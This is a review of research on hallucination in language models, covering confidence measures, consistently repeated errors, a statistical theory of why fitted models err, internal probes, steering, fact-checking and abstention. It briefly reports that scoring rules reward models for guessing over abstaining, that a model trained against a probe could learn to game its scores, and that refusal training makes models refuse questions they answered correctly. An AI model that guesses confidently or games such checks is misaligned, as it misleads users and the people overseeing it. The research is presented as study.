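Many hallucinations come with low confidence, but others don't. Gemma 2 9B, for example, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 as the maker of the Volvo B58, so a high probability doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If models were always less confident when they hallucinate, that would support the view that they can detect gaps in their knowledge. Measures of confidence also often disagree with one another.

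### Five measures of confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability of its whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. This product is small for long answers, so researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found that this average corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 per token for correct answers and 0.86 for incorrect ones, though the two groups overlapped heavily. The model's five most confident false answers scored about 0.95. Refusals also scored high, because a fluent statement of ignorance can be very probable text.

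The entropy of the next-token distribution takes the alternatives into account:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary and *p* is the token's probability. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if two tokens share it equally. A model that strongly favours Paris as the capital of France may still be undecided between starting with "Paris" and starting with "The", so entropy can be high when the answer isn't in doubt.

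Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to remove this effect of wording. They sample ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers go in one group if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. Semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ P(*c*) ln P(*c*),

where P(*c*) is the probability of group *c*. If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group works about as well.

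For example, suppose a model gives five answers when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib:

- KRAS G12C
- Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C
- It targets the G12C mutant of KRAS
- KRAS G12D
- Its target is KRAS G12D

The first three form one group and the last two another, so

SE = −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67.

If each wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 5 ≈ 1.61, even if all five answers meant G12C. Semantic entropy would be zero in that case. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. But grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one case, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so flagged a correct answer.

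A fourth measure, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true. Farquhar and colleagues' version, which also shows the model other sampled answers, averaged 0.698. Finally, one can ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. This is often the only option with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.

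| Signal | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Answers with close rivals | Wrong answers that the model strongly favours |
| Next-token entropy | Answers written when many continuations were likely | Wrong answers that the model strongly favours |
| Semantic entropy | Errors that change from sample to sample | Errors that the model repeats |
| P(True) | Answers that the model rejects when shown them | Errors that fit its stored associations |
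| Stated confidence | Answers that the model is inclined to withhold | Errors that it is ready to commit to |

Associated hallucinations are a clear example of the first gap. In tests by Cheang and colleagues, answer probability was no better than chance at detecting them.

### Errors that a model makes every time

If all five answers about sotorasib had been "G12D", they would form one group with probability 1, and semantic entropy would be zero. It would also be zero if all five were "G12C". Taking more samples wouldn't help, because the formula depends only on the sizes of the groups, which measure how strongly the model favours each answer and not whether that answer is right.

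In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
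| Probe on hidden states | 0.93 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy did worse on repeated errors partly by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected those errors for their agreement. But P(True) and the probe don't measure agreement, and they also did worse. Hidden states therefore contain some information about repeated errors, though less than about errors that vary. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised the score from 0.79 to 0.85, so those states contained information the first probe had not found.

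Larger models don't seem to make fewer repeated errors. Tan and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that vary became much rarer with size, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the total.

### High-certainty errors about known facts

A model might repeat an error because it never learned the right answer. To rule this out, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, began with questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six. They then put each question in a longer prompt. In one prompt, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students are taking a test and one of them has to answer. Simhi and colleagues kept the questions that the model now answered wrongly.

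The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the next highest, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers still counted as certain. About 20 percent of the wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral 7B, and at least 0.9 in the chat version.

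High-certainty errors also tended to occur on the same questions under both prompts. In Mistral's chat version, 36 percent of the TriviaQA questions that produced such an error under either prompt produced one under both, compared with 8 percent for randomly chosen errors. *HACK* (2025), a follow-up, sorts hallucinations by both certainty and knowledge.

In one example, Mistral's chat version named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban* with a probability of 0.99, though it had earlier answered Scholastic. Rowling wrote the book, so this looks like an associated hallucination.

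Two of the six examples that Simhi and colleagues print may not be errors. In one, the model named Molly Parker as the actor who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The answer key lists June Lockhart, who played her in the 1960s series, but Parker played her in the 2018 remake. In the other, the model gave "species richness" as the term for the number of species in an area, which is more exact than the key's "biodiversity". Mislabelled answers are a particular problem here because models will often be confident in correct answers that the key marks as wrong. Simhi and colleagues removed 10 to 45 percent of the apparent errors with rules designed to catch such cases, but those rules compare wording and can't recognise a second correct answer.

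The Alice and Bob prompt describes Alice as the smarter student and says that both only need to pass, so a model might give Bob a wrong answer to suit the story. The child's prompt, which has no such character, also produced high-certainty errors.

Even a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often it is right, should make some confident errors. It is wrong on a tenth of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.9. With the child's prompt, Mistral's chat version gave 1,338 wrong answers and 16,512 right ones on TriviaQA. About 270 of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9. Right answers tended to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, so at least 20 percent of the right answers, or about 3,300, should also have reached 0.9. The error rate among answers that reached 0.9 was then at most about 7.5 percent, and a calibrated model's could be as high as 10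 percent. We might expect fewer errors on questions that the model had already answered correctly six times, but high-certainty errors alone aren't evidence of a special process.

### Unanimous errors in financial questions

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested whether hidden states reveal errors that repeated sampling misses. Three models read extracts from company filings, found the relevant figures and calculated a result such as a percentage change. Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. On FinQA, a set of questions written by financial analysts, 15 to 23 percent of the confident answers were wrong.

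The table gives the AUROC among confident answers. The output signals are P(True) and three scores based on token probabilities.

| Model | Best output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The probes detected information that the output signals lacked, but most of it was present before the model began to answer, and in Llama the answer added almost nothing. The probes may therefore mainly be detecting which questions are hard. In a pilot test, a probe on an untrained copy of Qwen with random weights scored 0.625 from surface features of the text. The trained probes' scores also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang moved them between FinQA and a second set of financial questions. On that second set, their advantage over the output signals was smaller,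 and in two of the three models it was within the noise.

These errors aren't failures to recall facts, because the filings supplied the figures. In the largest group of errors, the model found the right figures but calculated the wrong result. The study shows that eight matching answers are weak evidence that the answer is true, and that hidden states can add some information. It doesn't show that the same would hold for facts the model has to recall, such as a birthplace.

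### Stated confidence and the decision to commit

When people say they are 90 percent sure, we assume they are estimating the chance that they are right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's stated confidence is also such an estimate. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". The model was not told about this choice in the first stage.

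Kumaran compared how well a signal predicted the decision with how well it predicted whether the answer was right:

gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

Across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, the gap averaged 0.16 for stated confidence and was close to zero for answer probability. In the four models that answered without writing out reasoning, answer probability also predicted correctness better (AUROC 0.62 to 0.80) than confidence stated on a ten-level labelled scale (0.53 to 0.65). In four reasoning models, stated confidence again predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 tests.

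The gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model withholds answers whenever its confidence is low, its confidence will predict that decision very well, even if it is only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that answer probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, separate from the evidence for that answer.

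That test seems less decisive than Kumaran suggests. Suppose a single internal estimate of correctness, with some random error, determines both the stated confidence and the decision. Removing the accurate part would leave the random error, which would predict the decision it helped cause but not whether the answer was correct. So the results fit either a separate readiness to commit or a poor estimate of truth that the model acts on. In both cases, though, something unrelated to truth affects the model's stated confidence and its decision.

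Kumaran also found that a probe on Gemma 4 31B's hidden state immediately after the answer, before the model was shown the choice, predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. The best probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the decision probe scored 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53, so most of the decision signal appeared with the answer. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction that did not overlap with answer probability changed how often the model abstained.

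### Four signals in one conversation

Tran tested Qwen2.5-7B on 200 trivia questions and measured four signals on the same conversations: stated confidence, the average probability of the answer's tokens, a probe trained on first answers, and P(True). The table shows the average change in each signal after the user's second message.

| User's second message | Stated confidence | Answer probability | Probe | P(True) |
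|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |

When the user simply asked again, the model's stated confidence fell and its answer probability rose, but accuracy hardly changed. When the user supplied the right answer, accuracy rose from about 0.6 to 0.845, but stated confidence fell further. Four other models showed a different pattern, but their stated confidence and answer probability also disagreed.

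The ranking of the signals also changed during the conversation. On first answers, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, and the other three were all about 0.85. After the user pushed a wrong answer, stated confidence scored 0.73, answer probability 0.63, the probe 0.65 and P(True) 0.86. A study's conclusion about whether confidence tracks truth could therefore depend heavily on which signal it measured.

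Tran argues that the signals can't all be estimates of a single underlying confidence. Something else must affect at least one of them, but they may still share a source, just as two thermometers can disagree because one is in the sun while both respond to the air temperature. A shared source would fit the three signals' similar scores on first answers, and later messages might then affect each signal differently.

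Tran also gave the model the option to abstain. The model abstained on 94 percent of the 81 wrong answers it had repeated when asked the same question again, but also on 62 percent of the answers it had got right both times. Whether it abstained did depend on something related to correctness, but using abstention to filter out errors would discard most of the right answers too.

### Why fitting a model to text produces errors

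Kalai and colleagues explain errors without looking inside the model. They compare writing true statements with the simpler task of classifying statements as valid or invalid. Half of the test statements are valid and come from the training distribution, and half are drawn at random from the plausible errors. A language model can do this task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of plausible errors.

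The classifier can fail in two ways, and both imply that the model writes errors:

1. Some errors may lie above the threshold. If they make up a share *a* of all possible errors, the model must write them at least *a* of the time, because each has a probability of more than 1/*E*.
2. Some valid statements may lie below the threshold. Suppose they make up a share *b* of the training distribution. A calibrated model also puts about *b* of its own output below the threshold. If there are *V* valid statements, they can account for at most *V*/*E* of this output, so the rest must be errors.

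The classifier's error rate is (*a* + *b*)/2, because half of the test statements are of each kind. Adding the two results gives

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − *V*/*E* − δ,

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at this threshold. Training keeps δ small. If the model put too much probability above the threshold, moving some of it below would fit the text better.

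Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't tell whether statements about them are true without having seen the facts. Birthdays are the standard example. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts are missing from the training text from the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once. Similarly, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species they have seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about a fifth.

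For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates. If *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears once and *N* is the number of examples, then with at least 99 percent probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of a person's birthday. Then *s* is 0.20, and the next two terms are about 0.005 and 0.015. A calibrated model must therefore give a wrong birthday at least 18 percent of the time. With only a million examples and the same *s*, the guaranteed minimum would be about 8 percent.

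The errors are mainly about people who don't appear in the training text. In that text, a date usually follows "was born on", so a model that fits the text well also produces a date, even though it has no way to determine the right one for these people. The errors needn't involve people mentioned once, because the model may have memorised their birthdays.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers train chat models further after this first stage, which could teach them to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for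 abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit.

They propose telling the model a confidence target *t* and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so the model should abstain.

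This shows which behaviour would score best, but not how much of models' guessing the tests cause. Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Developers can also reward abstention in training regardless of how public tests score it, as Llama 3's developers did.

### One training objective

*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, counted a statement as a fact only if the training distribution contained it. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it wrote a true statement that wasn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 version avoids this problem by letting researchers define errors as plausible falsehoods. But it still assumes that all the training text is valid, and the birthday bound assumes that the facts follow no pattern, so the bound doesn't apply when, for example, a model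 can infer a writer's native language from the writer's nationality.

The bound also has little bearing on well-documented facts. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get frequently mentioned facts wrong, but Calderon and colleagues found that most of the errors the largest models do make on such facts aren't due to missing knowledge. The Harry Potter error is similar, since the model had already given the right publisher. In their broader argument, Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to a poorly fitted model, but they don't identify what went wrong. The birthday argument fits unassociated hallucinations much better than associated ones.

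Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise responds "I don't know" makes no errors if the database is right. It isn't calibrated in their theory's sense, because it responds "I don't know" far more often than that answer appears in the text it would have to imitate.

The theory attributes both hallucination and correct recall to one training objective. Training a model to match the text leads it to give Einstein's real birthday and to give some date for a stranger. But one objective can produce many different circuits. Suppose one model uses the same circuit for every birthday, while a second uses known-entity features to send unfamiliar names to a separate guessing circuit. If the two models' probabilities match for every date, they have the same value of δ and the same error rate, so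 the theory can't be used to distinguish them.

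## What follows for detecting and reducing hallucination

A developer can reduce hallucination by catching false answers before users see them or by getting the model to produce fewer of them. Since some hallucinations use the recall process and others largely bypass it, a method that works on one kind may do little for the other. We can say exactly how the overlap between true and false answers limits detection.

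### A limit on internal detectors

Suppose a detector reads some signal from a model's hidden states and then accepts or flags the answer. Let *P* be the distribution of that signal over true answers and *Q* its distribution over false ones. If the detector accepts an answer whenever the signal falls in some set *A*, it accepts a share *P*(*A*) of the true answers and flags a share 1 − *Q*(*A*) of the false ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares:

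balanced accuracy = ½[*P*(*A*) + 1 − *Q*(*A*)] = ½[1 + *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)].

The total variation distance between the distributions, TV, is the largest value that *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) can reach for any choice of *A*. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector that reads only this signal therefore can't beat

best balanced accuracy = (1 + TV)/2.

For example, suppose the signal shows only whether recall was strong, medium or weak.

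| Recall | Share of true answers | Share of false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the detector accepts only answers with strong recall, *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. No other rule does better, so the best balanced accuracy is 0.7. More training data or a larger classifier can't raise this limit, because this detector can't distinguish a false answer with strong recall from a true one. When a town changes its mayor and the model gives the same answer before and after, TV is 0 and the limit is 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing.

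For most questions, unlike the one about the mayor, a hidden state reveals which question and answer it belongs to, and a given answer is either always true or always false if the facts stay fixed. The two distributions then barely overlap, so the formula allows a nearly perfect detector. But that detector would need information about which answers are true. The classifier that Li and colleagues trained on catalogue numbers alone may have succeeded this way, by learning which numbers were invented.

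A detector meant to work on new questions can use only signals that correct answers to different questions share, such as strong recall. In associated hallucinations, these signals overlap heavily with those in correct answers.

A detector with balanced accuracy *b* also shows that TV is at least 2*b* − 1. At one setting, Cheang and colleagues' probe caught 60 percent of associated hallucinations and flagged 32 percent of correct answers. Its balanced accuracy was 0.64, so TV was at least about 0.28. A weak probe doesn't give an upper limit on TV, since a better one might find a difference that it missed.

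### How one score can hide a blind spot

Researchers usually report a single AUROC for all of a model's errors. If a share *w* of the hallucinations are associated, a randomly chosen hallucination is associated with probability *w*. For a fixed detector, it follows that

overall AUROC = *w* × AUROC on associated + (1 − *w*) × AUROC on unassociated.

About 16 percent of Llama-3-8B's errors were associated. Using the scores that Cheang and colleagues report for the two types, 0.69 and 0.93, we get

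0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89.

An overall AUROC of 0.89 doesn't show that a detector works on associated hallucinations. A detector would get the same overall score if it scored 0.965 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.5, no better than guessing, on associated ones.

The score also depends on what people ask about. Among the most-viewed people, there were 14 associated hallucinations for every 34 unassociated ones, so *w* is about 0.29. The same detector's overall AUROC falls to about 0.86 because more of the errors are of the kind it handles badly.

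These figures are only illustrations, because Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type of hallucination, and the type isn't known in advance when a detector is in use. When they trained one probe on a mixture of the types, AUROC on unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. If that probe still scored 0.69 on associated hallucinations, its overall AUROC on Llama's errors would be about 0.78. Cheang and colleagues recommend that future studies report the two types separately.

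### Invented names in long answers

Most of the detectors described so far assess one short answer, but a long answer can contain dozens of names, dates and citations, some real and some invented. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag the invented ones as the model writes them.

The researchers asked models for long answers with as many specific details as possible. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity (a name, date or citation) and labelled it as supported, unsupported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinations. They trained a linear probe to score every token and gave each entity the highest score among its tokens, because an error may lie in only part of a phrase, such as the last digits of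 "born in 2002". In a second version, they also trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the model's layers.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

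The probes had seen no medical answers or mathematics problems in training, so the signal isn't limited to one subject. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, with a drop of less than 0.05. Probes trained only on short answers did about 0.10 worse on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

In long factual answers, the probe with adapters caught 72 percent of the hallucinated entities at a setting that also flagged 10 percent of the supported ones. If an answer had 50 entities and 5 were hallucinated, the probe would flag about 4 of the hallucinated ones and 4 or 5 of the supported ones, so roughly half of the warnings would be mistaken.

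Obeso and colleagues also ran one model's detector on text written by another. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the detector's score on its own model's text, so most of the signal doesn't depend on having produced the text. The signal may come from a name being unfamiliar to the reading model or fitting badly with what it has stored. A detector like this can be useful without identifying a process specific to hallucination. Larger models made better detectors of every model's errors, perhaps because they store more facts, though their adapters also had more parameters.

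The method targets invented entities, but Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that many errors instead state a false relation between real things. "Obama was born in Chicago" is one such error. The high score on TriviaQA, where wrong answers often name something real, suggests the probes catch some of these errors too. However, that score doesn't separate associated from unassociated hallucinations, and ordinary next-token entropy already reached 0.84 on the same questions.

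Later detectors build on this work. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, on the grounds that linear probes miss more complex patterns. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use one probe to find checkable claims and a second to detect which are hallucinated. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data. In live use, with a fixed threshold and only the first probe to locate claims, 85 percent of its flags were correct, but it caught only 56 percent of hallucinations.

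### Steering towards truth

Researchers have also tried using truth directions to reduce hallucination. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues shifted the activations of selected attention heads along directions that probes had linked to truthful answers. LLaMA models then answered more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The result suggested that models might often encode the correct answer even when they don't give it, and that a small change in activations might be enough to make them give it.

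Later experiments with related interventions show that such steering can have limited effect. When Kazei steered Qwen towards refusal, the opening words nearly always changed, but most of the wrong answers remained. Adding the same vector for every question can't supply a fact that the model never stored. Steering can improve an answer only if something in the model already favours the right one, or if declining to answer would be better.

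Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tested steering where valid options were always available. They used Qwen2.5-7B as a web agent, which chose actions such as clicking and typing on live websites. At each step, the prompt listed the actions possible on the current page, and the researchers counted any action not on the list as hallucinated. By this measure, 32.6 percent of 2,071 actions were hallucinated.

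In one task, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the site of CarMax, a used-car dealer. It tried to type into a search box that wasn't among the listed options, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop". Many other invented actions also involved elements, such as "Search" or "Explore", that suited the model's plan but weren't on the page. These errors look a little like associated hallucinations, since the model may have followed habits learned from other websites instead of the list. But they conflict with the prompt, so they provide little evidence about how models recall stored facts.

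A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80, before the model had written anything. Steering along a probe's direction, just before the model named the page element, corrected up to 85 percent of hallucinated actions and broke 7 percent of valid ones. Without steering, the model would hallucinate about 326 of 1,000 actions. At those rates, steering would correct 277 of them and break 47 of the 674 valid ones, leaving 96 hallucinated actions. A corrected action appears on the list but may still be wrong for the task.

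The direction worked much less well when Aghzal and colleagues changed the list from JSON to numbered lines. The information was the same, so the direction must have depended partly on the format. They also tried to correct hallucinated actions by strengthening some attention heads and weakening some MLP layers. The best combination fixed only 8.9 percent of them and broke 2.4 percent of valid actions. Hallucination therefore doesn't seem to come from a few faulty components that one could switch off.

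A program that compares each action with the list would catch every hallucinated action and never flag a valid one, because the researchers defined the error by that comparison. It would therefore detect these errors much more reliably than a probe with an AUROC of 0.80. Steering could still help by producing a replacement action.

### What an outside check adds

For most factual questions, the prompt doesn't list the true answers, so a checker has to find evidence elsewhere. That evidence can separate answers that look identical inside the model. If a detector reads both the hidden states and the town's current website, its inputs for Monday's true answer and Tuesday's false one differ, and TV can rise from 0 to 1 without any change in the model.

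Checking answers against an outside source also helps with associated hallucinations. A biography that gives Honolulu as Obama's birthplace is evidence against "Chicago", however strongly the model links Obama with Chicago. A second language model can help if it has stored facts that the first lacks. But two models trained on much the same text may share misleading associations, and neither will have information about events after its training ended.

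Outside checks also make mistakes. Obeso and colleagues tested their web-search labeller by planting errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. It caught 729 of the 904 errors (80.6 percent) and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of unchanged entities, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.82. In a separate test, a human annotator agreed with the labeller on 84 percent of 50 entities.

The best probe's balanced accuracy on long factual answers, about 0.81 at the setting described earlier, cannot be compared directly with the search's figure. The researchers tested the labeller on errors they had planted, but they scored the probe against the labeller's verdicts, so some of the probe's apparent mistakes may have been correct. A checker can also improve with better sources, while the probe is limited by what its model has stored.

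The main disadvantage of checking claims with web search is cost, because one sentence can contain many claims and each may need several searches. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 steps of one training run with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,000. Grading them with probes cost about $3,800.

Internal signals that take little compute can therefore help a reviewer decide which answers to check first. Wang tested this on the financial questions, where a human reviewer could compare each answer with the company's filing. About 30 of every 100 answers from Qwen3-8B were wrong. A reviewer who checked the 20 answers the probe ranked most suspicious would find about 14 of the errors and miss about 16 among the other 80 answers. The reviewer would find 11 by checking the top 20 ranked by P(True), and 6 by checking 20 at random.

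The benefit was greatest for answers that the model gave consistently. With the same review budget, the probe found 40 percent of the errors on which Qwen's repeated answers all agreed, while P(True) found 23 percent. But across all of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, the probe did no better than a combination of output signals. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which commercial services don't usually provide.

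Ranking answers this way misses the same errors that the detector misses. Associated hallucinations look much like correct recall, so many of them will go unchecked. A developer could catch some of them by also choosing answers to check on other grounds, such as how often the fact changes or how much harm an error would do.

### When the model lacks the fact

If a model has stored nothing relevant to a question and can't look up the answer, the best response is to abstain. Training can encourage this, but it also makes the model refuse some questions it would have answered correctly. After refusal training in Cheang and colleagues' experiment, Llama refused 82 percent of the questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and 29.5 percent of those it had answered correctly.

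We can apply these rates, together with the 28 percent for associated hallucinations, to 100 questions about the most-viewed people.

| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 52 | 37 |
| Associated hallucination | 14 | 10 |
| Unassociated hallucination | 34 | 6 |
| Refusal | 0 | 47 |

The model would give 15 fewer right answers and 32 fewer wrong ones. Its answers would be right 69 percent of the time, up from 52 percent. But associated hallucinations would make up 62 percent of the remaining errors, up from 29 percent. Most of the errors left after refusal training would thus be the kind that internal detectors are worst at catching. The calculation assumes that the model refuses questions about famous people as often as questions about anyone else, though it might well refuse them less often.

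A model can abstain without being trained to. Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama 3.3 70B's answer and substituted an abstention whenever a token's hallucination score passed a threshold. Without this intervention, the model attempted about 80 percent of SimpleQA's short factual questions and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucination meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which Obeso and colleagues consider impractical for ordinary use.

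The loss may be smaller than it appears if some of the refused answers were lucky guesses. A user might reasonably prefer "I don't know" to a guess that happened to be correct. Measuring how many of the refused answers were guesses would require separating correct guesses from correct recall, which neither study did.

### When the fact is stored but not produced

Abstaining wastes knowledge if the model has the right answer but fails to produce it. Calderon and colleagues found that having the model write out its reasoning recovers many such facts. Another option is to ask the model to reconsider a doubtful claim.

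Prasad and colleagues built a system that does this for long answers from Gemma 3 12B. When the monitoring probes flagged a claim, the model maintained, retracted or corrected it, using only its own parameters. Two further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores served as rewards during training. In use, the system generated 32 responses to each flagged claim, chose between retraction and correction by majority vote, and kept the highest-scoring response.

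A model rewarded for scoring well on a probe could learn to get good scores without hallucinating less. To prevent this, the researchers took the reward scores from a frozen copy of the original model, which training couldn't alter. Gemini graded the finished answers using web search and found fewer hallucinations. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for training the probes, so any systematic mistakes in its judgements could affect both the probes and the grading.

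The full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. Retraining the model accounted for 10 percentage points, and correcting or retracting the flagged claims accounted for another 13. The remaining 35 came from inserting those corrections while the model was still writing, after which it made fewer errors in the rest of the answer. The full system's answers averaged about 59 checkable claims, compared with 64 for the original model, so making fewer claims can explain only a little of the reduction.

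The monitor caught 56 of every 100 hallucinations that the retrained model still produced. The system replaced about 12 of those with a correct statement, properly retracted 20 and handled 24 badly. The 12 corrections suggest that the model sometimes had the right fact but had failed to use it, though a few may have been lucky guesses. For most of the other errors, the model either had no better answer or failed to find one.

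How many correct claims are lost depends on what happens after a false alarm. About 15 percent of the monitor's flags were on claims that the web search supported, and the model might needlessly retract some of those. But it can also keep a flagged claim, which it couldn't do under a rule of abstaining after every flag.

When the original model generated 256 responses to each flagged claim, choosing a correction by the probes' internal scores worked nearly 15 percentage points better than having Gemma grade its own responses. This resembles Gekhman and colleagues' finding that hidden states can rank answers better than the model does when asked. The advantage still depends on the model producing at least one good candidate.

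### When the model has stored a misleading association

When a false training text gives a model a false association, the best fix is to correct the text. Errors that come from accurate associations are harder to fix. A model might say that Obama was born in Chicago because it associates him with the city, where he did live. Deleting everything about Obama and Chicago would remove true facts along with the false birthplace. It would be better to strengthen the link between Obama's birth and Honolulu, so that the model gives the right birthplace.

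Among the studies described earlier, Yu and colleagues' is the closest test. They fine-tuned the parts of Llama-2 that retrieve and select facts. This raised accuracy on rephrased questions about 6 points more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the model gave wrong answers, not refusals, to about one in 22 questions it had previously answered correctly. The experiment also included enrichment failures, so it doesn't show how well the method corrects misleading associations in particular.

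This approach requires someone to identify the error and know the right answer. Editing one fact can also disturb others, as when the edit about Namibia's capital affected the answer to a question about Russia's. Developers can correct important known errors this way, but they can't list every misleading association in a large model.

General training against hallucination doesn't require a list. Prasad and colleagues' retrained model achieved its 10 percent improvement without abstaining more on the main test, where it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with the original's 63.6. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 69.2 to 67.2 percent, while most other scores barely changed. However, the researchers didn't divide the errors by cause, so the improvement could have come entirely from unassociated hallucinations.

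### When the fact changes

Retraining can correct an outdated answer, but the answer becomes false again the next time the fact changes. For questions about office-holders, prices or recent events, looking up the answer when someone asks is better. Retrieval supplies documents before the model answers, and verification compares the finished answer with those documents.

Retrieval alone isn't enough to prevent errors. The models in Wang's study were given the right filings and still made mistakes. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer every time, its reasoning left out at least one needed figure in 38 percent of cases, for example when it read the wrong year.

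Aghzal and colleagues' web agent likewise made up nearly a third of its actions, even though its prompt listed the valid ones. A model may not use the evidence it is given, so a separate step has to compare the answer with the source.

In the hidden-worlds experiment in *Why Didn't It Check?*, looking up the missing evidence removed every error and led to no wrong refusals, though 11 lookups didn't change the answer. The test was small, and its evidence was reliable and settled every question.

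Open web search is less reliable. A system that deleted every entity Obeso and colleagues' labeller flagged would lose 15.8 percent of the true entities in their test and still miss about a fifth of the errors. Showing users the source and letting them judge would avoid some of those losses.

### How readily current models guess

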